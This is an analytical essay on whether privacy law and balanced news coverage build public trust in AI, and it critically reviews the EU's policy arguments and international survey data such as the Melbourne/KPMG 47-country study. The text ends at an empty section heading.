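# Can privacy regulation and balanced media coverage build public trust in AI? The argument and the evidence

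## What is the claim that privacy law and balanced coverage build trust in AI?

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of ordinary people to depend on AI systems, and on the organisations that build, run and supervise them, when any of these could let them down. Governments made it a policy goal in the late 2010s, largely because they wanted people to use AI and feared that distrust would stop them. Officials, companies and academics have since proposed many ways to increase trust, and two of them recur. The first is that lawmakers protect personal data, because AI systems learn from data and are often used to judge the people it describes. The second is that journalists report the benefits and harms of AI in proportion, so that readers fear it no more than is warranted.

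A privacy law can't directly make anyone trust a chatbot. It has to change what companies do, people have to notice, and any confidence they gain has to extend to the AI as well as to the company. News coverage would also have to build trust through several steps.

### Trust in what?

A phone app might use AI to examine a photo of a mole and advise the user whether to see a doctor. She trusts the app if she is willing to depend on its advice even though it could miss a cancer. The app's trustworthiness depends on whether it catches most cancers and whether the company keeps her photos private or sells them. Her feelings about the app don't affect this, so she could trust an app that doesn't deserve it.

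Acceptance requires less than trust. Her neighbour may think it fine for the health service to offer the app and still never use it himself. Reliance is what people do, whatever they say they feel. A nurse whose clinic books appointments by the app's score relies on it even if she thinks it is rubbish. Researchers also use the term "calibrated trust" for trust that rises and falls with how well a system performs. If the app does well on pale skin and badly on dark skin, a user with calibrated trust follows its advice only for pale skin.

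People who tell a pollster whether they trust AI may be thinking of the app, the company behind it, or the authorities that are supposed to oversee the company. In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and John Richards of IBM argue that for most of the public, trust in AI depends mainly on the authorities. They start from a model of trust within organisations, in which a person judges a colleague's ability, goodwill and integrity, decides to accept the risk, and then acts. They think this model fails at every stage when applied to the public's trust in AI. People lack the expertise to judge the many AI systems around them and often don't know that they have met one. They worry about whether AI is good for society, rather than about the risk of leaving a task to a colleague. They also have little to decide, since a bank doesn't ask loan applicants whether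 they want an algorithm to score them. What remains is trust in "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for AI and the bodies with the power to enforce them, which Knowles and Richards distinguish from trust in the companies.

Knowles and Richards wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and their remark that the public are "not users of AI" is less accurate now that many people choose an AI tool and form their own view of it. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), from the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy institute, separates AI as a chosen tool from AI as "a system around you", such as software that ranks benefit claims or job applicants. The institute's staff expect usefulness, ease of use and comfort about sharing data to matter for the chosen tool. For the system around you, they point to institutional trust, perceived fairness and a sense of agency. Knowles and Richards's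 argument still fits this passive kind of exposure well.

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Antonio Estella goes further, concluding that it is "inconsequential" to speak of trust in AI systems at all. He defines trust as the belief that somebody will honour a commitment, which requires at least two persons. By that definition, the mole app is a poor candidate for trust because it has made no promises, though the company and the regulator have. This seems too strict, since people do depend on machines that could fail them. But the definition helps show what a privacy law can do, which is to bind the company, with much less influence over whether the app is right about the mole.

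### What the laws do

The best-known privacy law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, whether or not it uses AI. The organisation needs a legal ground for using the data, such as consent, and may collect and use only what it needs for stated purposes. It normally has 72 hours to report a serious leak to the authorities. People can demand a copy of the data held about them, have it corrected or in some cases erased, and contest some fully automated decisions. National data protection authorities investigate complaints and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its global annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law's preamble links strong enforcement to the trust that the digital economy needs to grow.

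The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 with obligations that begin in stages, regulates AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, its purpose includes promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The Act bans some practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, imposes transparency duties on others, and sets rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The GDPR governs what the mole app's company may do with the photo, while the AI Act covers whether the company has tested and documented the software and arranged for a human to oversee it.

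Stricter privacy rules do not always make AI systems better, because they can make it harder to test for bias. A developer who wants to know whether a system treats ethnic groups alike may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR tightly restricts. The AI Act, however, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments from July, extended this permission to organisations that only use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk class.

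### The legal argument

For privacy law to build trust in AI, four things have to be true:

1. The law restrains organisations that hold personal data and punishes those that misuse them.
2. People know of the law and believe that the authorities enforce it.
3. This belief raises their trust in the organisations that hold their data.
4. The trust carries over to the AI systems that those organisations build or run.

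Official statements tend to skip the middle of the list. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, predicted that an ethical approach would generate user trust and widen the uptake of AI. The panel's final text, published by the Commission as *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and includes "privacy and data governance" among its seven requirements. Those guidelines were voluntary. The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) made the case for binding law. It called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and said a clear regulatory framework "would build trust among consumers and businesses in AI" and so speed up its use. It named the goal an "ecosystem of trust". When the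 Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its digital chief, Margrethe Vestager, said that "trust is a must, not a nice-to-have". The White Paper's phrase "the need to build trust" also appears in the Act's preamble, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces in *Recital 6* (2024).

The European Commission's White Paper is awkward evidence for the claim that privacy law in particular builds trust. It noted that data protection law already applied to AI, yet it still found trust lacking nearly two years after the GDPR took effect. It explained that the opacity of AI systems makes the law hard to enforce, because an authority or an injured person can't easily check whether a decision broke the rules. The Commission therefore argued that new law aimed at AI would build trust. Readers often take this for a claim about privacy law, but one claim could be true without the other. Analysts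 at ITIF, a Washington think tank, doubt that stricter digital regulation raises trust.

Hilary Sutcliffe, who directs an initiative on trust in technology governance, wrote in the Carnegie Council's *three practical things that AI regulators need to do* (2022) that citizens trust governance most when they can see it working, with laws enforced and breaches made public. She wants individual regulators to be known to the public and to talk about their work, including when it goes wrong. She also doubts that fines are enough, since large companies often treat them as a cost of doing business.

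Knowles and Richards base the theory behind this claim on the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that shared symbols, norms and power hold an institution together. Patients, for example, recognise a doctor by the white coat. People see the norms when someone is punished for breaking them, and the norms lose their standing if rule-breakers go unpunished. People therefore judge an institution by the conduct of its representatives, which sociologists call "facework". For AI, good facework would include announcing that a harmful system has been found and withdrawn, and displaying a certificate only after a real audit. Many companies each certifying themselves would be bad facework. Knowles and Richards propose that developers document each AI system in a standard form for outside auditors, who would build up something like case law on which systems are acceptable. The public would never read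 the documents and would need to know only that someone competent does and has the authority to act.

This makes the legal argument harder to prove, because on this view even a well-drafted statute gives people no reason to trust anyone if they never see it at work. Enforcement is also slow. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, EU lawmakers acknowledged delays both in the technical standards for high-risk AI and in the national bodies meant to apply the AI Act.

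The law could also protect trust without anybody noticing. *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a response from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that accidents and misuse would undermine the trust the industry needs. If rules prevent accidents, they protect trust by preventing scandals, even among people who have never heard of the regulator. An opinion poll would struggle to detect this effect, because trust that a law preserved looks the same as trust that was never at risk.

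The step from trusting data holders to trusting AI systems needs the most attention but gets the least. A user may be sure that the company behind a mole-checking app will never sell her photo, yet have no idea whether the app can tell a cancer from a freckle. The Tony Blair Institute describes two pillars of trust in AI: confidence in the intentions behind it, and confidence that it works competently and reliably. It puts the protection of personal data under the second pillar, alongside reliable performance and human oversight. Privacy law can protect the data, but reliability has to come from somewhere else. The Institute does think that people who trust a regulator will feel better about the technology it regulates, so trust in the state could still lead to some trust in AI, even where a company's good conduct proves little about its software.

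### The media argument

The case for balanced coverage rests on four premises of its own:

1. News coverage of AI leans negative.
2. The lean lowers people's trust in AI.
3. More even coverage would raise it.
4. The rise would be deserved.

Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects of it stand out. For example, a journalist can describe the same face-recognition system as a way to find missing children or as a way to follow protesters. A negative frame does not prove that coverage is unfair. Coverage is balanced when its attention to benefits and harms matches the evidence for each, so balanced coverage of a technology that does mostly harm will be mostly negative. False balance means giving two sides equal space when the evidence for them is unequal. Counting negative and positive articles therefore cannot show by itself that reporters have been unfair, and anyone who says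 coverage is too negative should explain what the right proportion would be.

The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a body set up to promote trustworthy uses of data and AI, came close to making the complaint official. Its *Monitoring how public attitudes towards data and AI vary over time* (2022) announced a regular survey, with an analysis of media coverage, to help design governance for "a trustworthy environment". ITPro's *UK gov says media reports to blame for public distrust of AI* then reported that the Centre had named news stories as a key driver of negative views. The headline overstates this, because the relevant chapter of the Centre's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022) covers the media's influence on attitudes to data use, and attitudes to AI have a separate chapter. Here too, a claim about trust in those who collect data has become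 a claim about trust in AI.

The Tony Blair Institute comes closest to making the whole argument. Its September 2025 paper, which draws on a survey of 3,727 UK adults, notes that people's worries about data match the themes they remember from the news, and infers that stories about AI risk may be reinforcing public anxiety. The match could just as well arise because reporters and the public worry about the same real events. To show what is at stake, the institute cites genetically modified crops, which it thinks many countries shut out because of poor public perception, despite their potential to reduce hunger. It also opposes hype, citing the past "AI winters", when inflated promises led to cuts in research funding.

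Their remedy, though, is a government campaign rather than balanced coverage. They want ministers to talk about uses that people can picture, and to promise patients an appointment nine days sooner instead of praising an algorithm's efficiency. They also propose public lectures, training, and open days at institutions that use AI. They compare this to public-health campaigns for vaccines, and say government has "a legitimate role in moving public opinion towards beneficial technologies". Readers who distrust the government may well discount such a campaign. The Institute answers that persuasion alone will fail and that trust has to be "justified". Margetts and Mökander (2025), who both contributed to the Institute's paper, argue in *New report calls for decisive government action* that government must first make AI systems worthy of trust, through testing and proportionate regulation, and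 only then run its outreach. The order matters because the media argument has no other defence of its premise that the extra trust would be deserved. If the mole app misses cancers, for example, more favourable coverage would lead more people to trust it and leave their cancers undetected.

Knowles and Richards spread the blame more widely. They think AI started with a deficit of trust because people had heard stories for generations about machines escaping their makers before any real product existed. They say the press added to it by covering scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns, which made AI look like a tool for controlling minds. They also blame the sellers of AI, who market it as working "like magic" and describe software as "thinking", which makes it sound beyond human control. They recommend telling stories of AI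 doing good and being open about bad systems that have been caught and stopped, and they want AI's representatives to stop making grand promises about the future. A simple count of positive coverage would include some of what they object to, since an excited article about a machine that thinks like a person is favourable in tone but may still frighten people.

### The opposite prediction

These measures could lower trust by drawing people's attention to the dangers they are meant to address. Someone who had never wondered what websites do with her data may start to wonder when every site shows her a consent banner. A label reading "this text was written with AI" may inform her, but it may also make her suspicious of a text she would otherwise have believed.

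Writers on the other side concede parts of this. Knowles and Richards argue that explaining to the public how an AI system works would erode trust, because it implies that people need to check the system themselves when the institution should have done so for them. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that concern may have grown in Britain because greater awareness is "highlighting potential problems". Its paper also offers a good test case in SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to look for benefit fraud until a court ruled it unlawful. (The Institute says SyRI wrongly accused 26,000 people, but they were caught up in a separate Dutch affair over childcare benefits.) A Dutch reader could conclude from the ruling that the law works, or equally that her government had been running an unlawful surveillance system and that there may be others.

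The two arguments also conflict here. For a law to build trust through visible enforcement, people must hear about fines and breaches, which they do through the news. ITPro's list of the most-read British data stories includes the leak of home addresses from the New Year Honours list, for which the UK's data protection regulator fined the Cabinet Office in 2021. A tally of coverage would count that story as negative, but by Sutcliffe's argument, or Knowles and Richards's, a fine like this should reassure people. Reading the law can't settle whether readers take away the leak or the fine, because that is a question about psychology.

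### How to read the evidence

A correlation measures how strongly two things are related, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Suppose a survey finds a correlation of 0.3 between believing that the law keeps AI safe and trusting AI. Squaring 0.3 gives 0.09, so the belief is associated with about 9 per cent of the variation in trust. The correlation doesn't show which causes which. Belief in the law may produce trust, people who already like AI may assume that the law keeps it safe, or a generally trusting temperament may produce both. Researchers often adjust for factors such as age, income and education, which removes those explanations but not ones based on factors they didn't measure.

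In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different texts, such as an article on AI's benefits or one on its dangers, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the texts. The method's weakness is that the setting is unlike everyday life. Respondents read one article chosen by a researcher and answer minutes later, whereas outside the survey they skim dozens of stories over months and choose most of them themselves.

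Researchers can't assign national laws at random, so they usually study a real law by comparing changes in countries with and without it. In an invented example, trust in companies that hold personal data rises from 40 to 46 per cent in countries where a privacy law took effect, and from 38 to 42 per cent over the same years in countries without one. The difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is (46 − 40) − (42 − 38), or 2 percentage points. The first group's 6-point rise overstates the effect because trust was rising anyway. The method assumes that trust would have moved in parallel in both groups without the law, and researchers check this by looking at whether it did so beforehand. Many companies extended GDPR-style notices and settings to customers in countries the law didn't cover. If those changes reached the comparison countries, the estimate will usually be too small.

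Researchers measure trust on different scales, so they often state effects in standard deviations to compare studies. The standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are. When the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average. On a seven-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.3 of a point, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58 in every 100 people. That is a modest shift for one person, but it could matter across a whole country. Researchers also report standardised coefficients from large surveys, which are a different measure. A coefficient of 0.2 means that people one standard deviation higher in, for example, belief in regulation are on average 0.2 standard deviations higher in trust, with the other measured factors held equal. This is a correlation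 unless an experiment produced the difference in belief.

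## How many people trust AI, and is the number rising?

Just under half of people say they are willing to trust AI, according to *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest international surveys on the question. The share had fallen in the countries where the researchers had asked before. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey work at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped pay for the study.

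The team surveyed at least a thousand people in each country through online research panels, and matched nearly all the samples to official statistics on age, gender and region. They described one of four kinds of AI to each respondent, chosen at random: AI in general, generative AI (which produces text or images on request), AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, or AI that helps managers decide whom to hire and promote.

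### What the 46 per cent means

Gillespie and colleagues measured trust as people's willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. On a seven-point scale, 46 per cent were at least "somewhat willing", 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither. The study's summary calls 54 per cent "wary" by adding the undecided to the unwilling, but it would be just as accurate to say that more people lean towards trusting AI than against it.

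Trust varied with the kind of AI. Fifty-two per cent of people would trust AI in healthcare and 42 per cent would trust it in hiring, and healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. The researchers attributed this partly to people's trust in doctors, which fits Knowles and Richards's view that people judge AI by the institution behind it.

The team also asked whether people saw AI systems as trustworthy, and 58 per cent did. More people thought AI was accurate and helpful (65 per cent) than thought it was safe, secure and ethical, which included respecting privacy (52 per cent). If privacy law can raise trust at all, it is more likely to raise the second figure.

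Far more people accept AI than trust it. About 72 per cent accepted its use at least moderately, though only a third accepted it "highly" or "completely". The study classed 66 per cent as regular users, but that includes anyone who uses an AI tool every few months, and 38 per cent used one every week or every day. Some 42 per cent thought the benefits of AI were greater than the risks, 32 per cent thought the risks were greater, and 26 per cent thought the two were equal.

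### The fall between 2022 and 2024

In late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the same team had surveyed 17 of these countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, China, India, Brazil and Japan.

| Share of people in 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
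| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 50% | 41% |
| Employees who ever use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| Employees whose organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

The first row comes closest to showing a trend in trust itself, although it covers only willingness to rely on AI's output, not to share information with it. That willingness fell in 12 of the 17 countries. The average answer dropped from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale, where 4 means neither willing nor unwilling, so the typical respondent went from leaning slightly towards reliance to being neutral. Some countries changed much more. In Japan the share willing to rely on AI halved, from 43 to 21 per cent, and in Brazil the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks dropped from 71 to 44 per cent.

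This comparison has two limits. It leaves out generative AI, which the researchers hadn't asked about in 2022, so the fall concerns AI in general, in healthcare and in hiring. And "AI in general" may no longer mean the same thing to people. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a study for the polling organisation Pew by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), about three in ten US adults named chatbots as the technology that first comes to mind when they think of AI. Hardly anyone could have given that answer in late 2022, so some of the fall may reflect people judging a different technology.

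Trust in AI fell while use rose, even though people in the 2024 survey who trusted AI more also used it more. The correlation was 0.48, so trust is associated with about 23 per cent of the variation in use. One possible explanation is that a firm's AI users in 2022 might have been its enthusiasts, and by 2024 the firm had put AI into everybody's software, including the doubters'. Gillespie and colleagues suggest another explanation, that experience showed people what AI gets wrong and made them more careful. If so, part of the fall is good news, because people's trust has moved closer to what the systems deserve. The surveys can't confirm this, because different people answered each time and nobody checked whether people had become warier of the systems that deserved less trust.

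The polling company Ipsos has found nearly the opposite in its own yearly survey. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data from a Stanford University institute, the share of people who told Ipsos that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 per cent in 2022 to 59 per cent in 2025. The two surveys' results differ even within the same countries, so the changes Ipsos makes to its list of countries each year can't fully explain the gap. Ipsos recorded a rise of 12 points in Germany and 10 in France over those years, while the Melbourne team's average score for benefits against risks fell in both.

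I suspect the wording explains much of the difference. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI "products and services" have more benefits than drawbacks. The Melbourne team asks how the benefits compare with the *risks*, and lets people say they are equal. Somebody who finds a translation app handy and worries about faked videos could honestly agree with the Ipsos statement but not tell the Melbourne team that the benefits outweigh the risks. The two surveys agree on worry, and the share of people who told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous rose from 39 to 52 per cent.

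### Who trusts AI more

The widest gaps are between countries. Gillespie and colleagues divided them into advanced and emerging economies, using the International Monetary Fund's classification. In the emerging economies, 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, against 39 per cent in the advanced ones. Nigeria had the highest share, at 79 per cent, and Finland the lowest, at 25 per cent. Regular use was also higher in the emerging economies, at 80 per cent against 58 per cent.

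These samples are not representative of the emerging countries' populations. In India, 87 per cent of respondents had a university degree, and the researchers say their samples in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the population. The gap between the two groups of countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. But that adjustment can't show what people without internet access would have said, because none of them took part.

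People in emerging economies trust AI more than people in advanced economies, but lower concern about its risks doesn't seem to be the reason. In emerging economies 78 per cent were concerned, against 79 per cent in advanced economies. But 82 per cent in emerging economies said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI, against 65 per cent in advanced economies, and they were also more likely to think that existing laws keep AI safe. This weakens the case for trying to raise trust mainly by reducing people's worries, though a comparison between countries can't show what causes the difference.

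Within the whole sample, income and AI training made the largest differences:

| Group | Willing to trust AI |
|---|---|
| High income | 69% |
| Middle income | 45% |
| Low income | 32% |
| Some AI training or education | 60% |
| No AI training | 37% |
| University education | 52% |
| No university education | 39% |
| Aged 18–34 | 51% |
| Aged 35–54 | 48% |
| Aged 55 and over | 38% |

Men and women did not differ. The other groups overlap heavily. For example, 70 per cent of high earners had some AI training, compared with 18 per cent of low earners, so we can't tell from the table whether a course in AI would make a poorer person trust it more. The table also pools all 47 countries. Respondents in the emerging economies tended to be younger and more educated, so part of the gap between young and old may reflect differences between countries such as Nigeria and Finland.

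### What has happened since

Those answers are nearly two years old, and most of the newer surveys cover only one country. The longest series is American. Pew Research Center asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. It has barely moved since, and in June 2026 it was 52 per cent again. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021.

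The polling company Gallup instead found that pessimism fell and then rose again. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of Americans thought AI does more harm than good in 2023, compared with 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Gallup also measures trust in the organisations that use AI. The share of people who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent in the past year, though it is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Both pollsters found almost the same levels of worry and perceived harm among Americans in 2026 as in 2023, but their results differ for the years in between.

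The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports the Pew study's finding that 49 per cent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from roughly a third in 2024. Pew changed its question between the two surveys. It used to ask people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever* used one, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but I see no reason to doubt that use rose.

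The gap between using AI and trusting it is clearest among young people. In Pew's series, 29 per cent of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022, and 55 per cent are now, while among older adults most of the rise came in the first two years. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 per cent among 18- to 29-year-olds in one year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT. The Melbourne study found that younger people are more trusting, which may still be true worldwide but is a poor guide to young Americans in 2026.

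In Britain, the trend depends on which years are compared. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), the share of Britons who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2026. But Stanford HAI, using the same Ipsos series, reports a 5-point rise between 2022 and 2025.

Two British government surveys found similar levels of AI use, but this does not show that use has stopped growing. For the newer survey, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sent invitations to randomly chosen addresses, with paper forms for some households, and received 30,698 usable replies between November 2025 and March 2026. DSIT (2026) reports that 59 per cent of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, and that 74 per cent were concerned that the information it gives may be inaccurate. DSIT's *Public attitudes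 to data and AI* (2024) had found that six in ten had used chatbots in the previous three months, but that figure came from an online panel, which misses the people least likely to use AI. The newer survey is in its first year, so it has no earlier round to compare with.

People can also use AI while objecting to its spread. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the communications firm Edelman, reports a November 2025 poll in five countries that asked people whether they embrace or reject the growing use of AI, a question about acceptance. Among Americans, 17 per cent embraced it and 49 per cent rejected it. The figures were similar in Britain (18 and 46) and Germany (16 and 42). In China, 54 per cent embraced it and 10 per cent rejected it. Brazilians also leaned towards embracing it, but less strongly.

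People who don't use AI mostly don't name distrust as the main reason, although the European Commission's White Paper blamed lack of trust for slow uptake. In Pew's February survey, six in ten American non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about data privacy and accuracy. Among employees in the Melbourne study who never use AI at work, 58 per cent said that it wasn't helpful, required or used in their job, and only 12 per cent said that they didn't trust it. Distrust may explain some of the lack of interest, and many of Pew's non-users do worry about privacy. But even if everyone trusted AI, many people would still have no use for it.

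### Trust to do what?

Polls on trust in AI disagree partly because they ask different questions under the same heading.

When asked directly, about a third of respondents say they trust AI. In a February poll with the *Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 35 per cent trusted it at least a fair amount and 58 per cent trusted it not much or not at all.

The share of people who trust AI is lower when the question is about accuracy. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, summarised by AI Directory (2026), 21 per cent of Americans trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, 49 per cent only some of the time, and 27 per cent hardly ever. I think the common practice of counting everyone outside the 21 per cent as distrustful is a mistake. "Some of the time" is a sensible answer for a tool that is often right and sometimes confidently wrong. That answer might reflect calibrated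 trust if people knew when the tool was likely to be right, but the poll didn't measure this.

Polls about AI companies measure a different kind of trust. ABC News reported a CNN poll from June in which 69 per cent of Americans trusted the companies developing AI "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. A person can trust a chatbot's recipe and still think the company would sell her data. CNN's figure combines "a little" with "not at all", while Gallup counts "some" as trust, so a lukewarm respondent could be counted either way.

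Politics also affects trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans lack confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties had hardly differed. Both parties are judging the same software, so at least some of the change must be due to something other than how well AI works.

Survey questions about personal data come closest to measuring what a privacy law could change. In Pew's February survey, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3 per cent more secure. Ipsos asks whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, so it measures trust in the companies holding the data. In 2026, 37 per cent of Britons had that trust, against an average of 47 per cent across 32 countries. The average was 50 per cent in 2023 and 48 per cent in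 2025, so it has hardly changed as AI use has spread, although the list of countries Ipsos surveyed has changed.

A middle option can by itself change a poll's result. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 52 per cent of Americans chose the middle option, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 39 per cent said it does more harm and 9 per cent said it does more good. In the Quinnipiac poll, according to BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools*, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and a third expected more good, which leaves few people in between. Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, but I doubt that explains why Quinnipiac found nearly four times as many optimists.

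The organisation and purpose named in a question affect people's answers just as much when the question isn't about AI. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 85 per cent of British adults trusted the National Health Service to act in their best interest, 38 per cent trusted the government and 33 per cent social media companies. In its 2026 survey, 54 per cent were comfortable with businesses using data "to uncover patterns and trends", while 77 per cent were comfortable with businesses using the data they collect to make better decisions and deliver services. Companies usually improve their services by first looking for patterns in their data, so the two questions may describe much the same activity.

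## Why do people who think AI is well regulated trust it more?

People who believe that existing rules keep AI safe trust it much more than people who don't. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, this belief correlated with trust in AI at 0.67, so it is associated with about 45 per cent of the variation in trust. This is the best survey evidence that regulation builds trust. The belief also correlated with acceptance of AI (0.64) and, less closely, with using it (0.45).

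The researchers call this belief the perceived adequacy of regulation. They measured it by asking how far people agreed with four statements: that AI is adequately regulated, that current law helps ensure its use is safe, that governance processes are sufficient to protect against problems, and that there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable". On average, 43 per cent agreed, 38 per cent disagreed and 19 per cent were neutral. All four concern rules for AI in general, and none mentions privacy law.

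There are reasons to doubt that the correlation justifies legislation, and several of them come from the same survey.

### The model behind the claim

Gillespie and colleagues wanted to know which of several possible reasons for trusting AI mattered most. They used structural equation modelling, a technique that works in two stages. It first boils several survey questions down to one score for each theme, allowing for the randomness in any single answer. It then estimates how strongly each score goes with trust, with the other scores held equal. The researchers sorted the possible reasons into four groups:

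| Group | What it covers | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Belief that current rules are adequate; confidence in governments, companies, universities and health bodies to use AI in the public interest | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Benefits | Expecting AI to bring benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| AI literacy | Knowledge of AI, skill in using it, training | 0.11 | 0.12 |
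| Risks | Concern about AI's risks | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The 0.62 figure for institutions is large. A rise of one standard deviation in that score goes with enough extra trust to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 73% of it. Concern about risks has little relationship with trust when the other scores are equal.

Institutions have a smaller lead over benefits for acceptance than for trust. Their direct link with acceptance is 0.17 and their indirect link through trust is 0.27 (0.62 × 0.43), for a total of about 0.44. The total for benefits, calculated the same way, is 0.32.

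The model accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in trust, and the team got similar results from its 2022 survey of 17 countries, so the result is not a fluke of one sample. But the researchers chose the direction of cause and effect before they ran the model. A model in which trust leads people to believe in the rules could fit the same answers just as well. The report calls the four groups "drivers" and describes their "influence", but its appendix warns that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" because everyone answered one questionnaire at one time.

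### What goes into the 0.62

The institutions score isn't only about regulation. Someone could score highly because she admires her local hospital, without ever having thought about the law. The published correlations allow a rough separation. Confidence in organisations correlated with trust at 0.54 and with perceived adequacy at 0.51, while perceived adequacy correlated with trust at 0.67. If these were the only two influences on trust, the standardised coefficient for perceived adequacy would be (0.67 − 0.54 × 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51²), or about 0.53, and the coefficient for confidence would be about 0.27. The true figures will differ because this leaves out benefits, literacy and risks, but belief in the rules doesn't look like just a stand-in for liking the organisations.

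The overlap between the questions is a bigger problem. A person who says the safeguards make her feel comfortable with AI in hiring has come close to saying that she trusts AI in hiring. The model's measure of trust adds to the overlap, because it includes how trustworthy people think AI systems are, and one of those questions asks whether the systems are "safe and secure to use". A person who thinks AI is safe has little reason to deny that the law helps keep it safe. Some of the 0.67 must therefore come from asking nearly the same thing twice, but it is hard to say how much because the study reports the four statements as a single scale.

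Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. In the United Arab Emirates, 57 per cent agreed that regulation of AI is needed, 68 per cent that the current rules are adequate and more than half that there is already too much regulation. Someone could hold all three views, but they are hard to reconcile. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, since Indians were the most likely to call the rules adequate (73 per cent) and the least likely to say regulation was needed (48 per cent).

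### The law and what people believe about it

Most people who judge the rules don't know what they are. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83 per cent of people weren't aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5 per cent in the Czech Republic to 49 per cent in China. If 43 per cent thought well of the rules and only 17 per cent knew of any, at least 26 in every 100 people approved of rules they didn't know existed. (A European who knows the GDPR but thinks of it as a law about cookies would count as unaware here, although it applies to AI.)

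Regulation could build trust even among people who don't know the law, since Knowles and Richards argue that the public needs to know only that somebody competent is in charge. But if good regulators led people to believe that AI is well regulated, people under stricter rules should be more likely to believe it, and they don't seem to be. About 73 per cent of Indians and 69 per cent of Chinese people thought AI was adequately regulated, compared with 23 per cent of Finns, although Finland had both the GDPR and the new AI Act and India had no equivalent of the AI Act.

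The Finnish figure is less damning than it looks, because the AI Act's first obligations took effect in February 2025, just after the survey closed. Gillespie and colleagues compared countries under the Act with other advanced economies, found no difference in how adequate people thought regulation was or how aware of it they were, and attributed this to the timing. That's reasonable, but timing can't explain the gaps between countries under the same law. In Latvia, also in the EU, 52 per cent thought the rules adequate, more than twice the share in Finland.

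Income makes an even larger difference. Across the whole sample, 69 per cent of high earners thought the rules sufficient, compared with 28 per cent of low earners. Some of this gap reflects differences between countries, but rich and poor people in the same country live under the same AI law. High earners also have more training in AI and report more benefits from it, so they may simply be happier with how things are going.

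"Adequate" can also mean different things to different people. A person who wants AI left alone can truthfully say the existing rules are enough. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only countries where most people thought AI was over-regulated, and all four were among the six countries most satisfied with the rules. Finns, by contrast, were the most likely to say that regulation is needed (86 per cent), so their low opinion of the current rules could come from high standards as easily as from bad law. If so, the scale partly measures how much regulation people want, and those who want the least appear the most satisfied.

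### Trusting the regulator

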